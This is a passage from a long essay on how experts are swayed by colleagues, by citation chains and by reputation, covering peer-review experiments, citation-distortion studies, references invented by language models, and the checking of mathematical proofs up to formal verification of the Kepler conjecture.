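*Social Influence among Experts*, by Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, came closer to testing the effect of a colleague's verdict. The researchers recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools, about three quarters of them from Harvard, to review 47 short proposals for using computation on problems in human health. Reviewers worked alone online and gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The next screen showed that score beside a range, such as 2 to 5, supposedly from other reviewers. The researchers had invented the range, which always lay entirely above or below the reviewer's own score. The reviewer could then revise that score.

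Reviewers changed their score in 47 per cent of the reviews where they saw the invented range. A control group saw only their own scores again and had the same chance to revise, but none of its 30 reviews changed. Reviewers who revised moved towards the others in all but one case, and 87 per cent of them moved by a single point. Whether the invented colleagues came from the reviewer's own discipline or another one made no measurable difference.

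Whether 47 per cent is a lot depends on how much weight reviewers should give to other people's scores. Suppose a reviewer gave a 6 and learns that others gave between 2 and 5, with an average of 3.5. If that average should count only as much as the reviewer's own score, the best estimate is 4.75, and the average of several equally good reviewers should count for more. By that standard most people moved too little, as players do in the urn experiments. Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education, in *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, that taking other experts' opinions into account is generally good, but the opinions in this experiment were fictitious, so reviewers had no good reason to revise their scores. The actual awards used the initial scores. Only two of the six winners would have kept their place if the revised scores had been used.

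Reviewers who had given very high scores lowered them 64 per cent of the time, while those who had given very low scores raised them only 24 per cent of the time. A later paper by Jacqueline Lane and colleagues, quoted in Roberto's *Negativity Bias* (2022), also found that negative information has more influence. If sign-offs work the same way, a colleague's serious objection will sway an enthusiast more often than a colleague's praise will sway a sceptic, which makes a run of mistaken approvals harder to start. The evidence for this asymmetry is weaker than the raw figures suggest. The researchers couldn't randomise whether reviewers at the ends of the scale saw higher or lower scores, because someone who gives the lowest score can only see higher ones. Harsh reviewers may also simply be more stubborn. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and proposals, Teplitskiy and colleagues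 still found a gap of about 28 percentage points between reviewers who gave the highest scores and those who gave the lowest. In the middle of the scale, where the researchers could randomise the direction, reviewers raised and lowered their scores about equally often.

Prominence mattered in this experiment too, although no reviewer knew who the others were. The most cited 10% of reviewers were about 24 percentage points less likely to revise their scores than the rest. When the most prominent members of a group revise their scores least, the group's average moves towards their scores, even if nobody defers to their reputation.

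### Who speaks first in a review discussion

*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the first person to speak in a discussion among conference reviewers pulls the outcome towards their own view. The experiment took place at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, a large venue where three or four reviewers usually score each paper independently, then read one another's reviews and the authors' reply, and then discuss the paper online.

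The researchers selected 1,544 papers that looked borderline and on which the reviewers disagreed. For 755 papers, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later asked the harshest to join. For the other 789, they reversed the order. Inviting both reviewers each time kept the participants much the same, so only the order differed. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

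The requests strongly affected who spoke first. The most favourable reviewer opened 53 per cent of the discussions in the first group and 9 per cent in the second, while the harshest opened 15 per cent in the first and 59 per cent in the second. The conference accepted 21 per cent of the papers in the first group and 25 per cent in the second. If people herd behind the opening speaker, the first group should have had the higher acceptance rate. The difference ran the other way, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

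The trial rules out a large effect of the kind it was designed to detect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points lower to 1 point higher. The requests changed the opener from the harshest reviewer to the most favourable in roughly 44 per cent of papers, so dividing the upper limit of 1 point by 0.44 gives a rough limit for a complete switch. A favourable opener probably raises the chance of acceptance by no more than 2 or 3 points.

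The trial does not show that reviewers were independent of one another. They had all written reviews and could read each other's before the discussion began, so the opening message contained little new information. Unlike the checkers in the sequential model, they had formed a verdict before learning anyone else's. The trial had no group that discussed a paper without first writing reviews.

Reviewers in both groups also moved towards each other. Those who opened the discussion shifted their scores towards the middle, the other reviewers' shifts offset theirs, and the average score barely changed. The spread of scores on each paper shrank by about a fifth, whoever spoke first. This is herding in the broad sense, towards the group's average instead of its first speaker, and comparing two speaking orders cannot detect it.

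Agreement that reviewers reach through discussion may add little to a single reviewer's judgement. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Hofer and colleagues in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussion made the two members of a pair agree more, but it did not improve agreement between reviewers from different pairs. If combining two readings had improved each pair's judgement, different pairs should also have agreed more, so a pair's joint verdict was apparently little more informative than one reviewer's.

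The researchers also had to choose who went first, whereas in ordinary life people volunteer. In older laboratory studies of group discussion, the first proposal predicted the final decision well. But when Weisband picked the first proposer at random in 1992, that person had much less influence than one who had volunteered, perhaps because volunteers are more assertive or because the group knew the choice was random. The first mathematician to declare an AI-written proof correct is a volunteer and may well be famous, so the conference result is a poor guide to how much that declaration sways others.

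### Before the reading or after it

Timing may explain why an author's name influenced referees so much more than an opening speaker did. A referee who sees Smith's name on the first page reads the rest of the paper with that name in mind. The medical reviewers and the conference reviewers had already chosen a score when they learned what others thought, and most of the medical reviewers then kept their score or changed it by one point. None of these experiments varied the timing, and the tasks and fields differ, so this explanation is only plausible. It fits Banerjee's proposal to keep early judges apart until they have decided.

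Even the largest of these effects falls well short of a full cascade. Nearly a quarter of the referees who saw Smith's name recommended rejecting his paper, and more than half of the medical reviews did not change when colleagues unanimously disagreed. People seem to completely disregard their own findings less often than the basic model predicts, at least when they can form a reasonable opinion of the work.

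The medical experiment probably met that condition, since its proposals were at most three pages long, but a 400-page AI-written proof may not. None of the experiments described here had experts judge AI-produced research after seeing a colleague's verdict. An experiment on news judgements with an AI label, discussed later, addresses a related question. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026), a review of published randomised trials in working peer-review systems, notes that causal research on scientific evaluation is limited in general. A direct test would give reviewers an AI-written proof with a known flaw. Some would see a respected colleague's approval before opening the proof, and others only after filing a report. The test would then compare how many in each group reported the flaw.

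## Two scientific claims whose citations led back to little evidence

In the experiments, people examined a ball from an urn, a manuscript or a short proposal for themselves before making a final decision. But a researcher who repeats an accepted fact in the introduction to a paper has often examined only other papers. Researchers usually support such a fact with a citation, and the cited paper may only cite an earlier one. Papers linked in this way form a citation chain. Researchers who followed the chains behind a few well-known claims found much less evidence at the end than the number of citations suggested.

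### β-amyloid in muscle fibres

β-amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles have stated, as likely or as established, that it also plays a part in a muscle disease, sporadic inclusion body myositis. On this view, patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, which then injures them. The belief has guided both research and treatment trials. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced how it spread.

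Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, searched 766 English-language papers from PubMed, the main index of medical research. He looked for statements that β-amyloid, its precursor protein or the precursor's RNA is abnormally present in these patients' muscle fibres. He found such statements in 242 papers, copied them out, and recorded the citations given for each. Of the 675 citations, 636 supported the claim, 21 were critical and 18 neutral. He also noted whether each paper contained data from patients' muscle, reviewed the field, or described an animal or cell model. A colleague checked 17 per cent of the papers, including all those with patient data.

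The network contained 220,553 supportive citation paths. A path is any route from a paper to one it cites, and on to one that the second paper cites, for any number of steps. If A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to B to C. The number grows very fast when papers on a subject cite one another heavily. Suppose n papers appear in turn and each cites all the earlier ones. Any selection of two or more of them, arranged from newest to oldest, is then a path, so the number of paths is

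2ⁿ − n − 1.

Ten such papers produce 1,013 paths. Eighteen, with only 153 citations among them, produce 262,125 paths, more than Greenberg's entire network. A large number of paths therefore shows that papers cite one another a lot, but not how many people measured anything.

Greenberg used the kind of algorithm that ranks web pages in search engines to find the papers that the field treated as authorities. Of the top ten, four contained data from patients' muscle, five described animal or cell models, and one was a review. All ten supported the claim. The four with patient data all came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same results. None of the four reported how many fibres contained the protein, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish β-amyloid from its precursor. Because these four papers shared a laboratory and some weaknesses, they were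 probably worth little more than one independent check.

Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Within the network, the ten papers with patient data received 214 citations, and 94 per cent went to the four supportive ones. That is about 50 citations for each supportive paper and two for each of the others, an imbalance Greenberg calls citation bias.

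Rivalry between laboratories can't explain why some papers were neglected, because two of them came from the laboratory that had produced the four successful ones. One of the two reported that immune cells invading the muscle produced β-amyloid, and did so in other inflammatory muscle diseases too. Its authors later cited other data papers on β-amyloid 104 times but never cited this one. That may have been an honest oversight. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a lecturer describes citing three twin studies in talks for a year or two while forgetting a fourth that disagreed, despite having worked with the people who ran it.

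Some authors did cite contrary data but misreported it. One of the six papers found neither β-amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found them in only a few fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this result as support for the claim. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.

Greenberg calls it amplification when support for a claim grows through citations to papers that have no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supportive citation paths 777-fold. One review lay on 63 per cent of all paths, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for four papers chosen at random. No review mentioned the contrary data, so someone who learned the subject from reviews would not have known about the dispute.

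His third category is invention, in which a claim comes to be treated as fact without new evidence. For example, 27 papers stated that β-amyloid builds up before other abnormalities appear, which would make it look more like a cause of the disease than a by-product. They supported this with 37 citations, nine of which led to papers that didn't discuss the order of events. One paper presented the early build-up as fact but cited a paper that suggested only that the deposits "may represent early changes". Seven papers also listed conference abstracts as if they were full articles.

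The same habits appeared in grant applications. Greenberg used freedom of information law to request 27 proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and received nine. Eight of them contained citation bias or invention. Of their 23 citations to patient data, 20 went to the supportive papers, two went to a contrary paper that applicants misreported as supportive, and one acknowledged contrary evidence. One applicant justified a focus on β-amyloid by calling its accumulation "an early event", citing one paper that had offered this only as a hypothesis and another that had called it likely based on the first.

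Greenberg suggests the belief may have been an information cascade. But most authors in this network had probably never examined a patient's muscle for β-amyloid, so they had no evidence of their own to disregard. The laboratory that stopped citing its own contrary results fits the sequential model better.

The model also predicts that a little public evidence should break a cascade, yet six contrary papers did not break this one. The model assumes that everyone sees the public evidence, but few researchers will see a paper that no review mentions. Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the contrary papers then available, and five of the six became authorities. This result follows partly from the design of the simulation, since adding citations to a paper raises its rank, but it shows that a newcomer would have found an open dispute.

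### Forty per cent of crops and seventy per cent of water

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied Greenberg's method to two claims that appear throughout research on water and farming. The claims are that irrigated agriculture produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and that it accounts for 70 per cent of the freshwater people withdraw from rivers, lakes and aquifers. The World Bank uses the 70 per cent figure to argue that farming will have to give up water to homes and industry.

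The food network has 764 documents and 660 citations, and the water network has 2,926 documents and 2,803 citations. Both have fewer than one citation per document, while Greenberg's network has nearly three. The food network averages 1.3 paths per document that fail to reach data, and the water network averages 1.8. Greenberg's network averages about 900 paths per paper, counting paths of all kinds. The irrigation numbers spread through short chains of citations, without the dense group of reviews that kept the β-amyloid claim in circulation.

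Most of these short chains end without reaching evidence. In the food network, Puy and colleagues report that 40 per cent of citation paths end in a document that does not contain the claim, and another 40 per cent end in one that states it with neither data nor a citation. In the water network, each share is 30 per cent. At least six documents directly cite a 2014 United Nations report for the 40 per cent figure, which does not appear in it. Only about 1.5 per cent of the documents cited for the two numbers contain original data.

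The totals of 80 and 60 per cent may be somewhat too high. The formula in the paper's methods section counts documents with at least one chain leading to such an ending, rather than paths. A document with chains to both kinds of ending counts twice, and a document still counts if it also has a chain to real data. However, about 11 per cent of paths end in documents that the researchers could not obtain, and some of those may lack data too.

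Nobody knows where the two numbers came from. In the food network, the earliest source with its own calculation is a book by L'vovich, first published in Russian in 1974. He forecast that 40 per cent of the grain supply, rather than of all food, would have to come from irrigated land in 2000. In the water network, the earliest is a 1992 report by the World Resources Institute that relied on national statistics from a few countries. Each source is cited only once in its network, so probably neither did much to spread the numbers.

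The most cited source for both numbers is Aquastat, a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its figures on irrigated grain cover 47 of the world's roughly 190 countries, with none in Europe or the Americas. Almost all of these figures are imputed, and the compilers haven't updated them since 1995.

Puy and colleagues then estimated what the shares could be. For grain, the calculation needs the area of irrigated and rain-fed land and the yield of each:

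irrigated share = (irrigated yield × irrigated area) / (irrigated yield × irrigated area + rain-fed yield × rain-fed area).

Most of the uncertainty comes from the rain-fed area, which published estimates put at between 700 million and 1,600 million hectares. If 350 million irrigated hectares yield 4.5 tonnes each and rain-fed land yields 3.5 tonnes per hectare, the irrigated share is 39 per cent with the lowest estimate of rain-fed land and 22 per cent with the highest. When the researchers varied all four inputs across the published estimates, the share for wheat and maize ranged from 18 to 50 per cent. It was below 40 per cent in four out of five simulations.

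For water, the share ranged from 45 to 90 per cent, with 95 per cent of simulations between 70 and 85. So the familiar figure for crops is probably too high, at least for grain, while the figure for water is plausible and may be slightly low. The true uncertainty is probably larger than these ranges, because the global water models behind them all use the same map of irrigated land, although at least four others exist. The models therefore agree partly because they share that map.

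The wording also changed from one document to the next. In 9 per cent of paths, a hedged number such as "up to 40 per cent" became a firm one, but in about 8 per cent the reverse happened. Some authors changed the meaning by writing that irrigation consumes 70 per cent of freshwater, when the document they cited gave the share withdrawn for irrigation. Much of the water that farmers withdraw may flow back to rivers and aquifers, where others can use it.

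### Neglected evidence and missing evidence

Readers could have found the problem with the irrigation claims by opening the cited documents, since most contained no data. The same check would have missed the problem with the β-amyloid claims and reassured readers, because four of the most authoritative papers did contain supporting data. To find that problem, readers had to search for studies that the reviews had left out.

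The solutions differ too. By 2007, other laboratories had already published contrary findings on β-amyloid, so a fair review of existing papers would have shown that the evidence conflicted. For irrigation, hardly anyone had measured the global shares, so even a fair review would mainly have found that the data were missing.

Surgeons often remove tumours that have spread from the bowel to the lungs in selected patients, believing that this prolongs their lives. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) describes a citation network that Treasure and colleagues built from 51 follow-up studies of such patients. Fourteen of the studies cited a 1944 lecture on chest surgery that has almost nothing to do with the operation and that no literature search would find, so their authors had presumably copied the reference from one another. The network contained only two citations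 to a small 1980 paper by Åberg and colleagues, which questioned the operation's benefit and was the only study that had compared patients with and without it.

The follow-up studies could not show whether surgery prolonged survival, because surgeons had chosen patients whose disease was progressing slowly and who might have lived as long without it. A randomised trial later addressed this problem but stopped early because too few patients joined. Milosevic and colleagues reported in 2020 that median survival among its 93 patients was 3.5 years with surgery and 3.8 years without. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm, but patients who did not have surgery lived much longer than many surgeons had assumed.

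### What citation networks can't establish

A citation is not always an endorsement. Greenberg and Puy reduced this problem by counting only citations attached to the claim itself. But one paper in the irrigation network, on watering spinach, opens with the 40 per cent figure mainly to explain why the subject matters. Signing off a mathematical proof is usually more deliberate, so these networks may overstate how readily researchers vouch for results they haven't checked.

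Researchers also tend to study the citations of claims that already look suspect. Treasure had publicly challenged the lung operation in 2007, before he and his colleagues studied its citations. Other literatures show milder citation bias. According to *Selective citation in scientific literature*, studies that found harm to people from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not.

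Citation totals can also hide bias. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) examined 62 reviews from 1969 to 1984 that discussed whether changing the fat in heart patients' diets prevents further heart disease. Only one of four randomised trials supported such diets, and 23 of the 28 supportive reviews cited that trial and none of the other three. Yet the totals look balanced, because the three unsupportive trials together received 64 citations and the supportive one 57. More than half of the reviews were neutral or unsupportive, so the field was also in open disagreement.

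A claim with poor support may still be true, as the water figure may well be. Greenberg studied how belief in the β-amyloid claim spread and did no experiments to test it. His citation network is a reason to disregard how many papers repeat the claim. Judging whether it is true requires looking at the ten papers with patient data and any later findings.

### References to papers that do not exist

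The citation chains about irrigation often ended in a real document that didn't contain the claim. Language models sometimes invent references with a plausible title, authors and journal, so some chains now end in a paper that doesn't exist. Anyone who tried to read such a paper would fail to find it, so if the reference is published, probably none of the citing paper's authors or reviewers tried, or one did and let it pass.

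In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) looked for invented references in 17,842 papers from three major conferences on language processing. They compared the titles in reference lists with publication databases, then checked suspicious cases by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025, or 2.6 per cent of that year's papers. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers concentrated on references to a few common sources and gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

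Few counts are available yet for conferences held in 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 17 invented references in seven publications from that year's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a large computing education conference, up from 3 references in 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a search of the proceedings of four computer science conferences for references that researchers could not trace.

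The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. At least three people had reviewed each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding faulty references. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another large AI conference, has hired the company to check submissions.

| Accepted papers examined | Counted by | Earlier count | Latest count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
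| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | Sakai and colleagues | 20 papers (2024) | 275 papers (2025) |
| SIGCSE Technical Symposium | *Testing Our Foundations* | 3 references (2025) | 17 references (2026) |
| Four computer science conferences | *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | 0 references (2021) | 38 references (2025) |
| NeurIPS | GPTZero | none given | 100 references in 51 papers (2025) |

The methods differ too much to compare conferences, but every count that covers more than one year shows a rise. Most accepted papers had no invented references that anyone found, and those that did usually had only a few. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one of the extreme exceptions, a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. Faulty citations also appear in AI-written proofs, as a later section describes.

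*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate of invented references: 146,932 in 2025, partly extrapolated from data that ended in August. The researchers tried to match 111 million references from four large collections of papers to real publications. Some references failed to match even before language models, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase over that earlier failure rate as invented. The method can't identify which individual references are fake.

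They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication. About 85 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions. Peer review evidently did little to remove them, which is unsurprising if reviewers rarely look up references.

An invented reference can spread after publication without further use of a language model. It may begin when an author gives a model a partial description of a paper and asks for a formatted reference, which is one explanation NeurIPS gave to Fortune. Once the reference is published, a search engine such as Google Scholar may create an entry for the nonexistent paper because it has found a citation to it. A second author finds the entry and imports it into their own reference list. The entry then has two citations, so it looks more trustworthy to a third author.

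Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from the proceedings of a major conference, but the conference published no such paper. At least two real papers cite it. Their authors may have taken the reference from Google Scholar, so citing it doesn't prove that they used a language model.

In Goldman's terms, an author who copies a reference without opening it is a non-discriminating reflector, so the second citation adds no evidence that the paper is real. Software and people may both count it as evidence anyway. Zhao and colleagues themselves accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. An invented paper with enough citations would pass their test, so their estimate may miss the most widely cited fakes.

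Authors copied references long before language models, as the 1944 surgery lecture shows. Such copying is hard to detect. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* deals with authors who learn about a paper from another paper and cite it without citing the one that led them to it. Two papers that copied the same reference from a review therefore look as though their authors had each found and read the original.

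The names on an invented reference may also discourage readers from looking the paper up, if readers trust a prominent name there as the referees trusted Smith's name on a manuscript. When Zhao and colleagues could match the names on invented references to real researchers, those researchers had on average 69 per cent more publications than the researchers named on comparable real references.

An invented reference doesn't make a paper's own results wrong. Sakai and colleagues argue against automatic penalties, since reviewers accepted these papers for their main contributions. Invented references are also among the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can search for a title. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson about an invented citation involving her work.

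Software that looks up titles could remove many invented references before publication, but only if it does not count earlier citations as proof that a paper exists. It would not have caught the citation to the UN report that lacks the 40 per cent figure, because that report is real. Zhao and colleagues think citations to real papers that do not support the claim are more common than invented references, and there is still no reliable way to detect these mismatches automatically.

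## Mathematical proofs accepted on trust before AI

Mathematicians rely on one another's theorems without checking the proofs in detail, even though a published proof should contain everything a specialist needs to check it. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove observed this reliance in a 2010 study of refereeing. Some of those proofs are wrong, and a few errors have survived for years in work that many experts had read.

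### Voevodsky's two errors

In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2014), Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two of his own errors. One was in motivic cohomology, a theory that attaches algebraic quantities to shapes defined by polynomial equations. Earlier in the same field, Andrei Suslin had found a mistake in the proof of Lemma 1.1 of a groundbreaking 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch, soon after it was published. The new proof replaced one paragraph with thirty pages and did not become public until 1993.

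Voevodsky, Suslin and Eric Friedlander avoided Bloch's lemma by relying on a paper that Voevodsky wrote in 1992–93. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied this paper in seminars and used it in their work, and none of them noticed anything wrong. In 1999–2000, Voevodsky lectured on the subject while his colleague Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma, as stated, could not be saved. He proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

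The other error was in a paper Voevodsky wrote with Mikhail Kapranov, which he dates to 1989 and *Cahiers de Topologie et Géométrie Différentielle Catégoriques* published in 1991. They claimed to have proved an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's that links homotopy types to ∞-groupoids. A homotopy type is what remains of a shape when stretching and bending are ignored. An ∞-groupoid is an algebraic record of a shape's points, the paths between them, the ways of deforming one path into another, and so on without end.

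In October 1998, Carlos Simpson posted a paper whose argument implied that Kapranov and Voevodsky's main result could not be true. The two had considered a similar objection and had convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky remained sure they were right until the autumn of 2013.

### Why readers did not expose them

Voevodsky concluded that the seminars had missed the error in his lemma because readers hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author, it is hard to check, and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Trust and difficulty make each reader check less, but resemblance may do more harm because it leads different readers to skip the same step.

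Seminars that find nothing wrong are weak evidence that a proof is correct. Suppose ten seminar groups read a paper separately, each has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a fatal flaw, and none ever objects to a correct proof. A flawed paper would get past all ten groups 35 per cent of the time, so their silence multiplies the odds that the paper is correct by only 2.9. If one reader who checks every step and would catch the flaw 90 per cent of the time finds nothing, the odds are multiplied by 10. If all ten groups skip the same familiar-looking step, their silence raises the odds by even less than 2.9 times.

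The error in Voevodsky's paper with Kapranov lasted for a different reason. Simpson had a counterexample, which ought to outweigh any number of approvals, but he could not show where the published proof went wrong. Readers therefore could not easily tell which of the two arguments contained the mistake. Voevodsky adds that mathematics relies on trust based on reputation, and that he and Kapranov both had strong reputations by 1998. A counterexample protects against a run of mistaken approvals only if other people can check it more easily than the proof it contradicts.

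Simpson's paper led other researchers to doubt the result and not use it, but nobody came forward to challenge its authors. This was not an endorsement cascade, because the doubters kept their doubts and acted on them. But they never announced a verdict, so an outsider would have seen a published theorem by two respected mathematicians and one disputed objection. A journal editor told the sociologist Christian Greiffenhagen a similar story. The editor had asked several experts for an opinion on a paper and received no replies, then learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not found the mistake.

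### What referees say they check

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight publisher employees, and on about 100 referees' reports on correctness. Journals usually ask for only one such report, because checking a proof takes so much work that editors see a second report as wasted effort. The interviewees, most of whom also referee, said they spend an average of eight to ten hours on a paper, though some had spent 50 hours or even six weeks.

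Few referees read line by line. An experienced referee looks for the steps the argument depends on, often knowing from their own failed attempts where the difficulty must lie, and reads those closely. One referee opens a 70-page paper at page 37 because "this is where the action has to be". Referees also slow down if a lemma seems too strong or the writing suddenly becomes vague. They skim or skip what looks plausible. One admitted reading the excellent first part of a 34-page paper carefully and then simply believing the second.

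This is a sensible way to spend ten hours, and it probably catches more serious errors than reading every line with equal attention. But it leaves the plausible parts unread, and two referees who know the same field will tend to skip the same ones. A second report might therefore add less assurance than the work involved suggests.

Smaller studies summarised by Greiffenhagen found much the same. Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians, who typically checked in detail only what looked surprising or suspicious and took the author's reputation into account. Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors, only half of whom expected referees to check every detail. Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians, who disagreed about whether a referee should check everything or may trust certain authors.

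Editors said openly that referees read well-known authors less carefully. The finance referees who saw Vernon Smith's name were also more lenient, but mathematicians seem to apply this trust with some care. They trust an author only in areas where that author has a record, look harder when a specialist writes outside them, and remember who writes sloppy papers. Some editors defend the practice, arguing that authors are responsible for their own errors and that refereeing would break down if every paper were checked as closely as a newcomer's. That may be right, but it means a famous author's published theorem may have been checked less than an unknown author's.

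The best-known expert who supported a paper may not have checked its proof. Leading journals often begin by asking senior mathematicians for what Greiffenhagen (2023) calls "quick opinions" on a paper's importance. The editor asks someone, often a younger mathematician, to check the proof only if these opinions are favourable. An editor may also ask the author to suggest someone who has already read the paper closely. Outsiders who hear that a well-known specialist supported a paper can't tell whether that person vouched for the proof or only thought the theorem would matter if true.

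Referees often make clear in their reports how much they checked. Some certify that everything is correct, while one admits "I did not check everything in detail". But readers of the journal normally see only that it accepted the paper, so all these verdicts look like the same sign-off.

Important results can receive far more scrutiny. Two referees spent a summer checking part of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem. One of them, Nick Katz, had already heard Wiles lecture on the proof and had missed its fundamental flaw. As a referee, he emailed Wiles about every step he could not follow, until he asked a question that Wiles could not answer. Wiles later repaired the proof. Katz had the same expertise both times, so he probably found the flaw as a referee because he had to stop at each unclear step, which a listener can let pass. The error in Voevodsky's lemma was likewise missed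 in the seminars and found only when someone was checking every step.

### Reuse as a test

Most of the editors thought refereeing works reasonably well and large mistakes are rare in published work. They also thought checking continues after publication. Mathematicians usually find errors when they use a result in their own research or try to prove it another way, and the person who finds them is often the author. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, will not pay until at least two years after publication, and then only if mathematicians generally accept the solution.

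Reuse can provide a lot of evidence that a theorem is true. Suppose each new use of a false theorem has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A false theorem would then have only an 8 per cent chance of surviving 50 uses, so surviving them multiplies the odds that a theorem is true by 13. Age alone adds no such evidence for a theorem that nobody uses. The errors that survive are therefore likely to be concentrated in papers that few people need, where they do little harm unless someone starts to rely on one.

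Voevodsky's lemma had been in use for about six years when he found the mistake. Using a theorem tests its consequences, but everything people had derived from the lemma also followed from the weaker version he proved later, so no false result exposed the mistake. As a result, the error lasted for years and mattered little once he found it.

Errors of this kind are an argument for judging proofs by a more forgiving standard. *Transferable and fixable proofs*, a philosophical paper, observes that mathematicians accept some proofs with non-trivial but fixable mistakes. It rejects the view that experts must be able to convince themselves of an acceptable proof from the text alone, and proposes a weaker requirement called corrigibility. On this view, signing off on a proof is more like predicting that experts could repair any remaining mistakes than certifying that there are none. Bloch's lemma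 and Voevodsky's both meet this requirement, although repairing Bloch's took years. The theorem by Voevodsky and Kapranov does not, because its main claim was false.

The magazine Nautilus observes that two errors in about 60 papers is not a bad record for Voevodsky, but that count includes only the errors someone found. In 1935, Maurice Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Such a list can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many papers contain unnoticed errors. The belief that serious mistakes are rare rests mainly on experience with results that people use.

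Mathematicians also don't always accept a proof because a journal has approved it. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a major problem about whole numbers. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that it was not a proof, but in 2021 a journal published it, with Mochizuki as its chief editor. According to Greiffenhagen, some mathematicians accept it, others think it is flawed, and many have suspended judgement. A specific objection from two respected critics was enough to keep the journal's approval from setting off a cascade of endorsements.

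### The Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, but it was too large for even a willing panel of referees to finish checking. The conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the original proof as a long mathematical text with three major pieces of computer code.

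The panel spent years checking the proof and reported that they were nearly certain it was correct but could not certify all of it. Readers therefore knew that part of the proof remained unchecked, and more refereeing of the same kind seemed unlikely to settle whether it was correct.

In January 2003, Hales announced a project called Flyspeck to verify the proof formally. The full original proof appeared in print in 2006. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports the completed verification, which showed that the referees' near certainty had been justified.

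### What a proof assistant checks

Formal verification means writing a proof in a language that lets a program check every step against a formally stated theorem. The program is called a proof assistant. Flyspeck used two, HOL Light and Isabelle, and Lean is another.

An ordinary proof that the sum of two even numbers is even might say that a = 2m and b = 2n, so a + b is even. The formal version has to begin with a definition, for example that a number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. It then needs the step 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), the rule of arithmetic that permits it, and the statement that m + n is the required k. If the writer leaves out a step that the software can't fill in, the software rejects the proof. It doesn't accept "it is easy to see" as a justification, so it checks the plausible passages that referees skip as strictly as the difficult ones.

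A proof assistant contains a lot of code for finding steps and simplifying formulas, and some of that code will have faults. HOL Light limits the effect of these faults by allowing only a small core, the kernel, to create theorems. The kernel implements a few basic rules of logic, such as the rule that "p" and "if p then q" give "q", and it checks every step the other code produces. A fault outside the kernel may prevent a correct proof from going through, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid step. People who want to trust the result therefore need to examine only a few hundred lines of code closely, rather than the whole program.

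The kernel receives only the formal text, so its result does not depend on how many mathematicians approved the proof earlier or how famous they are. It therefore meets Goldman's condition. Anyone can repeat the check. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, a 2 GHz processor can verify the main statement in about five hours. That statement reduces the conjecture to three large computations, which also need verifying.

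Repeating the check with the same kernel guards only against a faulty computer or a false report, because a fault in the kernel would affect every run. Checking the proof with a separately written kernel would give more assurance.

### What it leaves open

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that this statement means what mathematicians think it means. The Kepler conjecture shows how the two can come apart. Take spheres of radius 1 and let N(r) be the number of their centres within distance r of a fixed point. A formal version of the conjecture can say that for every packing there is a constant c such that, for all r of at least 1,

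N(r) ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

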